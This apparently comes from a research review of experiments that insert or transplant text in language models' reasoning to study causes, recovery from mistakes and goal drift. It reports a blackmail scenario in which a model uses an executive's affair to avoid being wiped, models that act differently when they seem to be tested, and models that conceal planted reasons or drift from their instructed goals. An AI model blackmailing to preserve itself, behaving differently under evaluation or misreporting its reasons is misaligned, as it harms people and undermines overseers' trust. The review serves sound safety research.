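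Montoya, Haskins and Adams showed in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that a behaviour can persist even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention the cause. They trained coding models to add type hints, which are notes on what kind of data a piece of code expects, more often in situations that looked like tests than in ones that looked like real use. They then resampled the reasoning until they could detect no mention of being tested. The difference in the use of type hints between the two situations was still 7.0 per cent in their main model and 65.3 per cent in a smaller one. They knew the models had this behaviour because they had trained it in.

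Experimenters can also look for a cause by changing the scenario instead of the reasoning. In an experiment in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, reported apparent surveillance to others in 65 per cent of runs. When the experimenters replaced the surveillance material with something mundane, the rate fell to zero. This identifies what triggers the behaviour but not why the model acts on it, because without the surveillance material the model has nothing to report, whatever its reason for reporting would have been. Removing the wipe from Alex's inbox would have the same limitation.

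### Borrowed sentences and resampled ones

Macar and colleagues also tried to dissuade the models from blackmail by inserting sentences into their reasoning. These sentences raised doubts, ethical concerns or possible consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the approach. The off-policy sentences were handwritten, or taken from a different model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in another run. For the on-policy sentences, the researchers had the model write a batch of candidates at the point of insertion and kept those that expressed the intended meaning.

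The researchers inserted sentences at the five points in each chain with the highest counterfactual importance. The off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the outcome. The resampled ones had much larger effects and reduced blackmail by up to 100 per cent for some targets. The pattern was the same in a second scenario, about whistleblowing, and for insertions at random points in the blackmail chains.

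The immediate effects were much more alike. To measure them, Macar and colleagues compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it. They recorded whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift |
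| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Same model, another run | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the plan more often than handwritten ones, but by less than three percentage points. The final outcomes could still differ greatly, because 128 characters is only about twenty words and the model may return to its old plan later.

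A plan shift also doesn't always lead away from misconduct. In one example, the model was reasoning that only Kyle's passcode could start the wipe. The inserted sentence was a question about whether this was really the right approach, and the model turned to using Kyle's affair to get him removed. The judge counted this as a plan shift. So the two kinds of sentence seem to interrupt the model about equally often, but an interruption from a resampled sentence is more likely to last and to lead to a better plan.

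In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues attribute the weak effect of off-policy text to error correction, in which the model treats the inserted step as "not me" or "not relevant" and ignores or overwrites it.

In Macar and colleagues' experiments, the inserted sentences probably had little effect more because they were irrelevant than because the model hadn't written them. Sentences from the model's other runs were in its own style and still had little effect. The researchers also had an agent write sentences using the log probabilities, which show how likely the tested model was to write each token. Those sentences were also less effective than resampled ones, so improbable wording can't be the whole explanation.

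A borrowed sentence often lacks a connection to the chain of thought around it. One sentence from another run was "Is that within the realm of possible actions?" It was inserted after a remark that seven minutes were left, so "that" no longer referred to any action, and the model went on thinking about the deadline. By contrast, in one resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," the model rejected an idea it had just raised, that Jessica, the woman Kyle was seeing, might have his passcode.

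A resampled sentence may therefore contain more than the meaning researchers selected it for, such as an objection to a specific plan or the beginning of a new one. A handwritten sentence in the same category may express only general uncertainty. If so, some of the advantage that Macar and colleagues attribute to on-policy text comes from its specificity.

The insertion points could also favour resampling. A model tends to write an ethical doubt where it is already inclined to, and its decision may be easier to change at those points. If the filter finds no suitable candidate elsewhere, the on-policy results come disproportionately from points where the decision is easier to change.

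An experimenter could control for the second explanation by comparing only the points where all four kinds of sentence are available. To test the first, specificity, they could have another model reword each resampled sentence while keeping its references to Kyle, the passcode and the current plan. If the reworded sentences work just as well as the originals, evaluators can write effective insertions by hand, as long as they fit them closely to the context.

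Results from mathematics give the specificity explanation some support. In problems from MATH, a collection of competition questions, handwritten sentences had no immediate effect in 9.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.3 per cent for resampled ones. Handwritten sentences also shifted the plan more often, in 64.7 per cent of cases against 55.1. The average immediate effect was still slightly stronger for resampled sentences, at 3.84 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 5. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. A suggestion to recheck the last step makes sense almost anywhere, though it may not lead the model to recover from a planted error.

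### Handwritten sentences that do change the outcome

Off-policy sentences can have very large effects. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1 and two Qwen3 models for 50 different lists in which one answer nearly always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century. They then inserted first-person reasoning against that answer, for example that the list must not include Einstein because he was human and "I hate human". Across the 50 questions, the insertion reduced the share of lists containing the expected answer from more than 99 per cent to 26 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 and 8 per cent for each Qwen model.

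A milder reason, that pseudoscientific groups had co-opted Einstein's name, also worked. With this reason inserted, the expected answer still appeared in 44 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's lists, 7 per cent of the larger Qwen model's and 14 per cent of the smaller one's.

The inserted text states a decision, "NO Einstein", whereas Macar and colleagues inserted a sentence of doubt, which leaves the decision open. The question also does little to push the model back toward naming Einstein, since a list without him is still a list of scientists. In the blackmail scenario, by contrast, the emails about the model's imminent wipe stay in its context and can push it back at every new token.

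Hao and colleagues also found that the placement of the text mattered. In a case study with Lincoln as the name to avoid, a model attributed the omission to the user when the hint was in the user's message, but wrote "I should avoid Lincoln" when the hint was in its own reasoning.

The planted reasoning in the extreme version is misaligned, but leaving Einstein off a list harms nobody. The experiment shows that planted reasoning can steer these models, but it doesn't show that a planted hatred of humans would lead them to hurt someone.

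Hao and colleagues then asked the models why they had left the name out. With the extreme version, the models gave the planted reason in only 1 to 18 per cent of cases and usually made up a more respectable one. With the milder version, they gave the planted reason in 14 to 71 per cent of cases. Hao and colleagues describe this as concealment. However, they counted an answer as disclosure only if the model attributed the planted reasoning to itself, so a model that correctly said the passage was not its own would have counted as failing to disclose.

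Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, used a design that better separates the effect of a sentence's meaning from the effect of inserting any sentence at all. They gave 52 harmful requests to Qwen3-32B, chose a chain of thought for each that didn't mention being tested, replaced one sentence and sampled 50 continuations. One replacement stated that the user was testing the model's ability to follow complex instructions, and another that the user was testing its ability to refuse. The model refused 21.9 percentage points less often after the sentence about instructions.

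Both sentences were planted and similar in form, so comparing their results should largely cancel out any general effect of artificial text. Ten of the 11 wordings tested shifted behaviour in the predicted direction, and a second open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, showed the same trends. If an evaluator planted only one of these sentences, the measured refusal rate would depend heavily on which one they chose.

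Zhuang and Aranguri also tried removing such thoughts. They took chains in which the model had written about being tested, cut them just before that sentence and sampled new continuations. In 66 per cent of these the model wrote the same kind of thought again, just over half of those times in the very next sentence. This is the problem that resilience is meant to measure. They concluded that the test therefore couldn't isolate the sentence's effect in Qwen3-32B. Aranguri and Bloom had earlier found that in Kimi K2.5 the sentence itself did drive the change in behaviour. Models seem to differ in how much their behaviour depends on a single sentence rather than on the context before it.

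### Transplanted reasoning

An evaluator can also copy a whole line of reasoning from one prompt into another. Macar and colleagues did this with a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a line saying that a professor favoured one of the wrong answers. They found 40 questions where this hint made the model choose that answer at least ten percentage points more often over 100 attempts. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

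Next they removed the hint from the question. They gave the model only the first sentence of the chosen chain and sampled 100 continuations, then did the same with the first two sentences, and so on to the end. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as sentences were added, which suggests that the hint didn't usually work through one decisive step. Even with the hint gone, the model didn't immediately correct the biased reasoning.

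Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". They say the hint slightly biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of direction in these models' reasoning, appeared 30 per cent less often when the hint was present. The reasoning may therefore contain no single false sentence for a monitor to find.

The middle of the curve is more informative than the end, because by the end the planted text has usually stated the answer. Lanham and colleagues had avoided rewording complete chains of thought for the same reason.

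*Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an independent rerun on a personal website, planted the 14-billion-parameter model's hinted reasoning in two much smaller models. With the full chain planted, the share of hinted answers rose from 29 to 93 per cent in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that was also distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and from 31 to 77 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B, which has a different training history.

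The rerun also planted the larger model's correct reasoning, a control that the original lacked. Correct answers then rose from 33 to 91 per cent in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36 to 84 per cent in Qwen3-1.7B. So the small models mostly followed the planted text to whichever answer it led to, and weren't especially prone to biased reasoning.

When Qwen3-1.7B did resist planted reasoning, it seems to have done so because it already leaned toward another answer, not because it could detect bias. On seven of 35 questions, it resisted the hinted reasoning but followed the correct reasoning, and without planted text it had almost never chosen the hinted answer to those questions. On six others, it followed the hinted reasoning but resisted the correct reasoning, and without planted text it had rarely found the correct answer. The rerun also found that the original set of 47 candidate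 problems contained only 38 different questions, so the original results rest on slightly fewer independent cases than they appear to.

Single sentences from another model's reasoning, which is off-policy text, had little effect in the blackmail scenario, but a long passage of such reasoning moved Qwen3-1.7B's answers by more than 46 percentage points on average. The tasks differed, but the amount of text may also help explain the different results. A full chain of thought supplies the facts and intermediate conclusions that lead to an answer, so the model continuing from it has less to work out for itself.

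Macar and colleagues found similar small biases without planting anything foreign. They had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview candidates for an IT job, changing only the name on each résumé. They generated 500 chains of thought for each version and resampled once from every sentence. After grouping similar sentences into clusters, they estimated the effect of a cluster $C$ as the average change in the chance of a "yes" when one of its sentences $s_i$ appears:

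$$\text{Effect}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{s_i\in C}\big[\,p(\text{yes}\mid \text{CoT}_{1\dots i})-p(\text{yes}\mid \text{CoT}_{1\dots i-1})\,\big].$$

For one résumé, the model's reminder that it only had to decide whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a "yes" by 7.5 percentage points. For another, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered that chance by 5.9 points. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99 per cent of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

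Some of the influential sentences appeared more often for Black women's names than for White men's, or the reverse. In a separate regression, such differences in frequency accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in decisions between the two groups. The relationship is correlational and was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

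## Recovery from planted mistakes

Lanham and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's reasoning to find out whether the model used that reasoning. The same edit can also test whether a model recovers from a mistake. In a recovery test, the evaluator starts the model's reasoning with a faulty passage and leaves out the end-of-reasoning marker, so the model can keep thinking before it answers. The evaluator then compares the model's accuracy on the same questions with and without the passage.

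Suppose the question asks for the total cost of 12 pens at £3 each and 5 notebooks at £4 each. The right answer is 36 + 20 = £56. The evaluator plants "The pens cost 12 × 3 = £38" and lets the model continue. If the model adds £20 and answers £58, it has carried the mistake forward. If it rechecks the pens and answers £56, it has recovered. Suppose it answers correctly in 95 of 100 runs without the planted mistake and 57 of 100 runs with it. Its accuracy has dropped by 38 percentage points, to 60 per cent of its original level. A model that always recovered would score about 95 with or without the mistake.

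This score depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't show how the model reached it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models often give the right answer even though an injected error has corrupted their written reasoning. The score counts these answers as recoveries, though someone grading the reasoning would mark them as failures.

### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

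In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang, Lee and colleagues planted four kinds of thought:

- uninformative: rambling with no information about the problem
- irrelevant: reasoning about a completely different question
- misdirecting: reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- incorrect: reasoning about the right question that ends in a wrong answer

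The researchers wrote the rambling thoughts by hand and took the other planted thoughts from models' own reasoning. For the incorrect thoughts, they used a 1.5-billion-parameter model because it makes many mistakes. They mainly tested five R1-Distill models, which have 7 to 70 billion parameters and learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. The 2,064 questions covered mathematics, science and coding.

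The researchers first showed each model a question with a thought and asked whether the thought was useful. The larger models recognised irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but all the models were poor at recognising incorrect ones. The researchers then planted the same thoughts in the models' reasoning. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, in the worst case by 92 per cent of its original value. Irrelevant thoughts were among the most damaging, even though the larger models could easily recognise them when asked.

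Part of this gap may arise because the prompt in the recognition task told the model which fault to look for, such as whether the thought had solved a different problem, while nothing in the recovery task did. A general instruction to watch for mistakes changed accuracy by only −0.05 to +0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the planted thought raised accuracy by 0.15 to 0.34 for incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Even then, the models reached at most about half of their accuracy without a planted thought on those two kinds.

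Full-length thoughts are a severe test because they can end with a stated final answer, and the model then has to reopen an argument that looks finished. Yang and colleagues also planted only the first tenth of an irrelevant thought, which leaves much more room to recover. In that test, the smallest R1-Distill model scored 1.3 times as high as the largest, and larger models also tended to do worse in two other model families.

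The researchers read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures on these short thoughts. In 28 of them, the model kept working on the wrong problem. It re-evaluated its reasoning at least once in 29 of the 30, but only to check steps within the wrong problem. In 16 of 30 successes, the model identified that the reasoning was about another question. In nine it worked the problem out in the final response, and in five it was right by chance.

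These models would rarely start thinking about photosynthesis when asked about a polynomial, so testing them with planted irrelevant thoughts shows little about how they handle ordinary mistakes. Yang and colleagues considered studying mistakes the models make without intervention, but found them hard to detect or even define.

### The same mistake in the user's words

A model that fails to correct a planted mistake may not know the right answer, or may know it and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tried to tell these apart by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the error is in the model's own unfinished reply. In the other, it is in the user's message and the model starts a new reply. Tsui defines the "blind spot" as

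$$B=1-\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the model's text})}{P(\text{correct}\mid\text{error in the user's text})}.$$

Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer in 65.2 per cent of school mathematics problems when the error was in the user's message, but in only 1.9 per cent when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy between the two cases, is $1-0.019/0.652$, or about 97 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training, and 41.4 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which still accepted prefills.

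Tsui also added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's own text. The table gives the average accuracy of the models without reasoning training.

| Questions and errors | Error in model's text | Error in user's text | Model's text, then "Wait" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trivial questions, simple wrong answers | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| School mathematics, injected errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
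| Harder mathematics, errors other models really made | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

The models could often correct mistakes that they left standing in their own text, but it is less clear that they left them because the text was their own. In the simplest example, the planted reply "The answer is 3" is already complete, so the model can end its turn there. When the error is in a user's message, the model has to write a reply. If much of the blind spot came from stopping too early, that would explain the strong effect of "Wait". Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's label from the effect of the position in the conversation. An evaluator could try to separate them with a full-turn prefill, putting the error in a finished assistant message and having the user ask neutrally for a final answer.

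Changing the model's internal activations gave a partial answer. Tsui computed the average difference between activations in the two versions and subtracted a multiple of it while the model processed its own error. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised accuracy on school mathematics from 1.9 to as much as 31.4 per cent, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" barely moved the activations in this direction, so it seems to work differently.

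Models trained to reason had small blind spots, and sometimes negative ones. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that such models recover badly, because the two scores use different baselines. A small blind spot means that a model does about equally well whether the error is in its own text or the user's, but it may do badly in both cases. On the harder mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model was right 48.9 per cent of the time with the error in its own text and 49.1 per cent with the error in the user's, so its blind spot was almost zero even though it got about half the questions wrong.

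### Mistakes in a long task history

A model working through a long task may have many earlier mistakes in its context. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) planted such mistakes in a simple running-sum task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. The model receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the user names a word, and the model adds its value to the total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones of which a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

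The paper counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The test therefore measures whether old mistakes lead to new ones, not whether the model repairs the old ones.

Sinha and colleagues found that planted mistakes led to new ones. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the planted error rate rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. The length of the history can't explain the drop, because they compared histories of the same length. Large models answering without a thinking stage, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still got worse as the share of errors grew. The researchers suggest that a model trained to predict likely text will continue an error-filled history with more errors, and that larger models are better at this kind of prediction.

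Qwen3 models with thinking turned on didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning never referred back to those answers, so they may have avoided the planted mistakes by ignoring them rather than by detecting them. Removing old turns from the context also helped models that didn't think. Ignoring the past works in a running sum because the model still has all the user's words and can add them up again, but an agent that has already paid the wrong person can't fix the mistake by ignoring it.

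Sinha and colleagues also point out that if an experimenter changes an earlier answer but leaves the correct working above it, the history contradicts itself. The test may then measure how the model handles contradictions, or teach it to distrust its own reasoning. When they generated faulty working to match the faulty answers, accuracy still fell as errors increased. But the experimenter has to choose the mix of mistakes in that working, which can come from misreading the dictionary or adding incorrectly.

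### Newer agents and mistakes with consequences

In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) studied mistakes that had already changed the environment. Ten open-weight models attempted customer-service and other tool-based tasks in simulated environments. The researchers selected 129 points from these attempts, each just after an error, such as turning on roaming for the wrong phone line. They restored the history and the environment's state at each point, then had 12 models continue, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol. The researchers did not insert the errors, but most runs started from another model's history, so the prefix was usually still off-policy.

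To recover completely, the agent must fix the error, leave protected data intact and finish the task. In tasks with a simulated user, it must also tell the user about the error. GPT-6.1-sol did best. It recovered completely 16 per cent of the time unaided and 27 per cent when the researchers supplied a repair plan. No other model exceeded 3 per cent unaided. But GPT-6.1-sol ran on only 75 of the 129 checkpoints, so the comparison is not exact.

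These rates partly reflect the choice of errors. The researchers showed that 15 of the 129 errors were impossible to fix and found no fix for another 57. Among the fixable errors in the two environments where GPT-6.1-sol ran, the best model completed 54 per cent of recoveries with a plan.

The models often failed to correct an error even when told about it. On the customer-service tasks, GPT-6.1-sol corrected 24 per cent of errors unaided, 29 per cent when told that there was an error, 37 per cent when told where it was and 42 per cent with a plan. The other 11 models corrected none until they had a plan. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026), four smaller open models failed mainly because they didn't notice errors while reasoning, but they solved fewer than 40 per cent of problems even when told where the error was.

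Task success did not reliably indicate recovery. In one environment, 84 runs passed the task's test, but 40 of them left the original error uncorrected, in some cases a duplicate payment. Comparing only success rates would have counted those 40 runs as recoveries.

### Why a model's own mistakes can be harder to fix

A natural mistake comes from a weakness in the model, and the same weakness can make the model miss the mistake when it checks. An evaluator chooses a planted mistake, so it may not match any weakness in the model. Suppose a model wrongly believes that 7 × 8 is 54. When it writes 54 and then checks, it gets 54 again and moves on. If an evaluator plants 6 × 4 = 26 and the model knows the answer is 24, the same kind of check exposes the error.

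Planted mistakes can also be harder to recover from than the model's own. An evaluator can write a long, confident argument with none of the doubts the model would have expressed, or start the model on a problem it would never have confused with the real one.

Tsui's results suggest that natural mistakes are often harder for models to correct than planted ones. With the error in the user's message, Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer in 89.5 per cent of the school problems with planted errors and 57.6 per cent of the harder problems with other models' errors. When the errors were its own, from a separate collection of mathematics problems, it did so in only 6.4 per cent, or 12.5 per cent with the most difficult competition problems excluded. The comparison is uneven because a model's own errors come from questions it got wrong, which are harder for it on average, but a deployed model also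 makes its mistakes on the questions it finds hard. Tsui describes the 64.5 per cent blind spot as a product of the controlled design, not an estimate of how often models fail to correct themselves in use.

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, made a closer comparison. They trained three small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) on four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the worked solutions contained artificial errors, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The researchers trained the models to write the admission and the correction, but not the error. To test a model, they cut a solution just after its first error and let the model continue. The error was either artificial or made by a copy of the same model trained only on correct solutions.

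On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 per cent of the artificial errors and 8 per cent of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83 per cent of the artificial errors and 20 per cent of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78 per cent of the natural errors in multiplication, but it corrected only 40 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of the artificial ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the original mistake in a quarter of cases.

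Unrealistic artificial errors don't seem to explain the drop on multiplication. When the researchers drew 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 natural multiplication errors, at least one draw matched the natural error exactly in more than 95 per cent of cases for every model. The errors did differ in where they occurred, because the artificial ones were placed at random and the natural ones fell where the model was prone to make them. The researchers report this check only for multiplication, so unrealistic errors could still explain the larger drop on Sudoku.

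A model can also return to the same mistake after a fresh start. In *It Takes 8 Tokens*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) took problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had failed in four attempts. With eight more attempts per problem, the model solved 18.1 per cent of them. The figure rose to 23.2 per cent when a different model, similar in size but weaker at mathematics, wrote eight tokens near the start of the reasoning. These off-policy tokens may have helped by moving the model away from its usual wrong path. Planted text could make recovery look easier for the same reason.

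Evaluators can avoid using text the model didn't write by having it continue from partway through its own failed attempts. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at mathematics competition problems at ten evenly spaced points and sampled 16 continuations from each. In the examples it shows, the success rate was high from early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low. An early cut may come before the mistake, so success from there may only mean that the model avoided the mistake the second time. To measure recovery, the evaluator has to know where the mistake is and cut after it.

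### Training on flawed starts

If models recover badly from flawed reasoning, developers can train them on it. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) first showed that a bad start can make a model much less safe. A 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model answered 72.2 per cent of harmful requests safely, but only 35.1 per cent when it had to continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning.

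Their training method, RECAP, uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and learns from their rewards. For some harmful requests, the reasoning begins with a passage that leads towards compliance. For some harmless requests, it begins with a passage that leads towards refusal. The reward depends on the final response, so the model has to abandon the planted reasoning to score well. If attempt $i$ earns reward $R_i$, its advantage is

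$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over all attempts at the same prompt. Training makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. It skips the planted tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write the flawed opening itself.

The table compares RECAP with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same requests, for an 8-billion-parameter model. Each score is the percentage of responses that a judge rated safe.

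| Test | Original model | Ordinary training | RECAP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| Harmful requests with planted unsafe reasoning | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Jailbreak prompts, nothing planted | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

By itself, the second row could reflect practice on the test format, since RECAP trains models on planted unsafe reasoning. However, the planted text in the test came from a different model than the text used in training, so the trained model hadn't just learned to spot one model's style. The third row is better evidence of a general effect because those prompts contain no planted reasoning. RECAP also helped against several kinds of attack not used in training, and the model still answered harmless requests.

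A model trained with a flawed start on every harmful request was less safe than one trained with flawed starts on only some of them, though still safer than a model with ordinary training. Peng and colleagues think the first model hadn't learned to begin safe reasoning by itself.

Even the general improvement may not be an ability to find mistakes. In RECAP, the planted reasoning always leads toward the wrong response, so a model can succeed by ignoring it and judging the request afresh. That is sensible for safety, where the request usually contains enough information to decide, but in a long proof whose first nine steps are right, it would throw away correct work. An evaluator could check for this by also planting sound reasoning and seeing whether the model keeps it.

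Wu and colleagues' Sudoku result is the clearest case of a high score that didn't carry over, but other training has transferred better. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that contained corrections, more than 98 per cent of them not about mathematics, and the model's blind spot on the three test sets fell by 76 per cent. On school mathematics, some of that fall came from a drop in the denominator, accuracy with the error in the user's message, from 65.2 to 55.6 per cent. Most of the improvement was still real, because accuracy with the error in the model's own text rose from 1.9 to 36.3 per cent.

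*Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) applied the idea to mathematics by training models to continue from the openings of failed answers. It then tested how well each model recovered when started 10 to 90 per cent of the way through its own wrong answers. Using the model's own answers avoids the problem of foreign text, but the test closely resembles the training. The starting points also differ between models, so a better model might be recovering from mistakes that are harder to correct.

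Agents seem to recover more often from an error when they have already recovered from one of the same type. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of earlier and later errors to see whether recovering from one helps with the next. Agents recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors when both errors were of the same type and 47.5 per cent when the types differed. The agents may have learned something from the first recovery that applied only to similar errors. But some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent that has recovered from an easy type is likely to recover from that type again. Comparing the same later error with and without the earlier recovery in the agent's history would separate the two explanations.

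## Agents given a history of drift or sabotage

An agent's history can be free of errors and still mislead it. Suppose the payroll assistant has instructions to make the figures correct, but has spent forty steps making the program run faster. Each step may be competent work, but an agent that takes over at step forty-one has to notice that the steps all serve the wrong goal, and may then have to undo changes that look good.

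Goal drift is an agent's movement away from the goal it was instructed to pursue. Researchers study it by starting a model from a long planted history, taken from its own run or another model's. Sabotage tests also start from a planted history, but one that shows an agent working against the people it is supposed to help.

### A fund manager that has to change goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each run a simulated hedge fund. The system prompt told the agent either to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in or to maximise profit. Each step was one quarter of a year. The agent received a budget and a list of stocks with growth forecasts, and used tools to look up emissions and trade stocks. The researchers made polluting companies grow fast and clean ones slowly, so no purchase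 could serve both goals.

In some runs, the agent received news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy clients. These messages put pressure on the agent but contained no instruction to change its goal. When the system prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.25 to 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal", and that it should ignore the other goal, removed most of the drift.

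In a second, harder setting, the agent had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion, then switch at once to minimising emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. The researchers decided in advance when the fund would reach $5 billion, whatever the agent did. The profit phase lasted 2 to 64 steps, and they scored the ten steps after it. When the scoring began, the agent had done nothing wrong, but its context was full of examples of it buying oil companies.

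The tested model wrote the text, but the researchers selected it. They sampled one profit phase per model, and resampled if the model ended that phase with less than 95 per cent of its portfolio in profitable stocks. They then started 20 scored runs from the phase they kept.

They measured two kinds of drift:

$$GD_{\text{actions}}=\max(0,\ \phi_b-\phi_e),\qquad GD_{\text{inaction}}=\max(0,\ \psi_e-\psi_b).$$

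Here $\phi$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to its final goal, and $\psi$ is the share of the closing portfolio still in stocks suited to its temporary goal. The subscript $e$ marks the scored run, and $b$ marks a baseline run in which the same model starts with no investments and no pressure. If a model invests 60 per cent of its budget correctly in the scored run and 80 per cent in the baseline, its drift through action is 0.2.

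Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift through action in any of its 240 runs, even after 64 steps and about 86,000 tokens of history. Drift through inaction was generally larger. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks without pressure, but increasingly failed to sell the old ones.

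### The same portfolio with an empty context

By the end of the profit phase, the context contained a long record of profit-seeking, and the fund held a lot of high-emission stocks. The record might explain the drift, but so might the holdings, since a large and varied portfolio takes more work to sell.

To separate the effect of the record from that of the portfolio, Arike and colleagues deleted the record at the switch and kept the portfolio and the system prompt. They applied no pressure in these runs. Without the record, a longer profit phase no longer produced significantly more drift. They concluded that the trend was caused by the growing number of examples in the context, not by the growing portfolio.

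This is good evidence that the portfolio alone doesn't cause the drift, but part of the drift may still depend on it. An agent can't fail to sell stocks it doesn't own, so drift through inaction requires both the holdings and something that stops the agent from selling them. The opposite test would keep the record and replace the portfolio with clean stocks. That would be awkward to run because the tools would return holdings that contradict the record.

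Deleting the record also made the task easier because the agent no longer had to notice the switch to the second phase. An agent with an empty context is in the second phase from its first message, and when it checks the fund's size, it finds more than $5 billion. Some of the drift in the full runs may therefore come from agents failing to notice the switch, rather than from the influence of past examples.

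Arike and colleagues also tested which features of the text mattered. In one test, they replaced the profit phase with a single user message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. So the distance between the system prompt and the current step explains little of the drift by itself.

In another test, Arike and colleagues kept the user's messages but replaced everything the agent had written or received from its tools with a nonsense sentence. Drift rose with the number of nonsense turns, which fits the idea that models copy patterns in their context. But a model that copies nonsense can't call its tools, so it gets the maximum drift score without having taken up any goal. They also compared each model's scores in this test with its original scores, but across only five phase lengths. The correlations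 ranged from 0.16 to 0.89, and most were not statistically significant. They call the result suggestive, which seems right.

They also swapped histories between their best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their worst, GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own, at every length tested. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed drift through action for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Most of the individual differences were not significant, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did far better than GPT-4o mini from either history.

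The swap is interesting because both histories showed an agent obeying its instructions to maximise profit. Arike and colleagues suggest that the stronger model's reasoning contains reminders of the overall goal, which help whichever model continues from it. They also found runs in which an agent did not notice it had left the wrong stocks unsold until someone asked it to state its goal.

### Newer models take over from a weaker one

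Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so well on Arike and colleagues' tests that they advised against using them to compare future models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) made the environment difficult again by having newer models take over a weaker agent's run.

The researchers tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the last two both with and without thinking. The models' goal was profit, but they were under pressure to lower emissions. Without a planted history, all these models kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted from it. The researchers took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and made each newer model continue it for ten steps, still under pressure.

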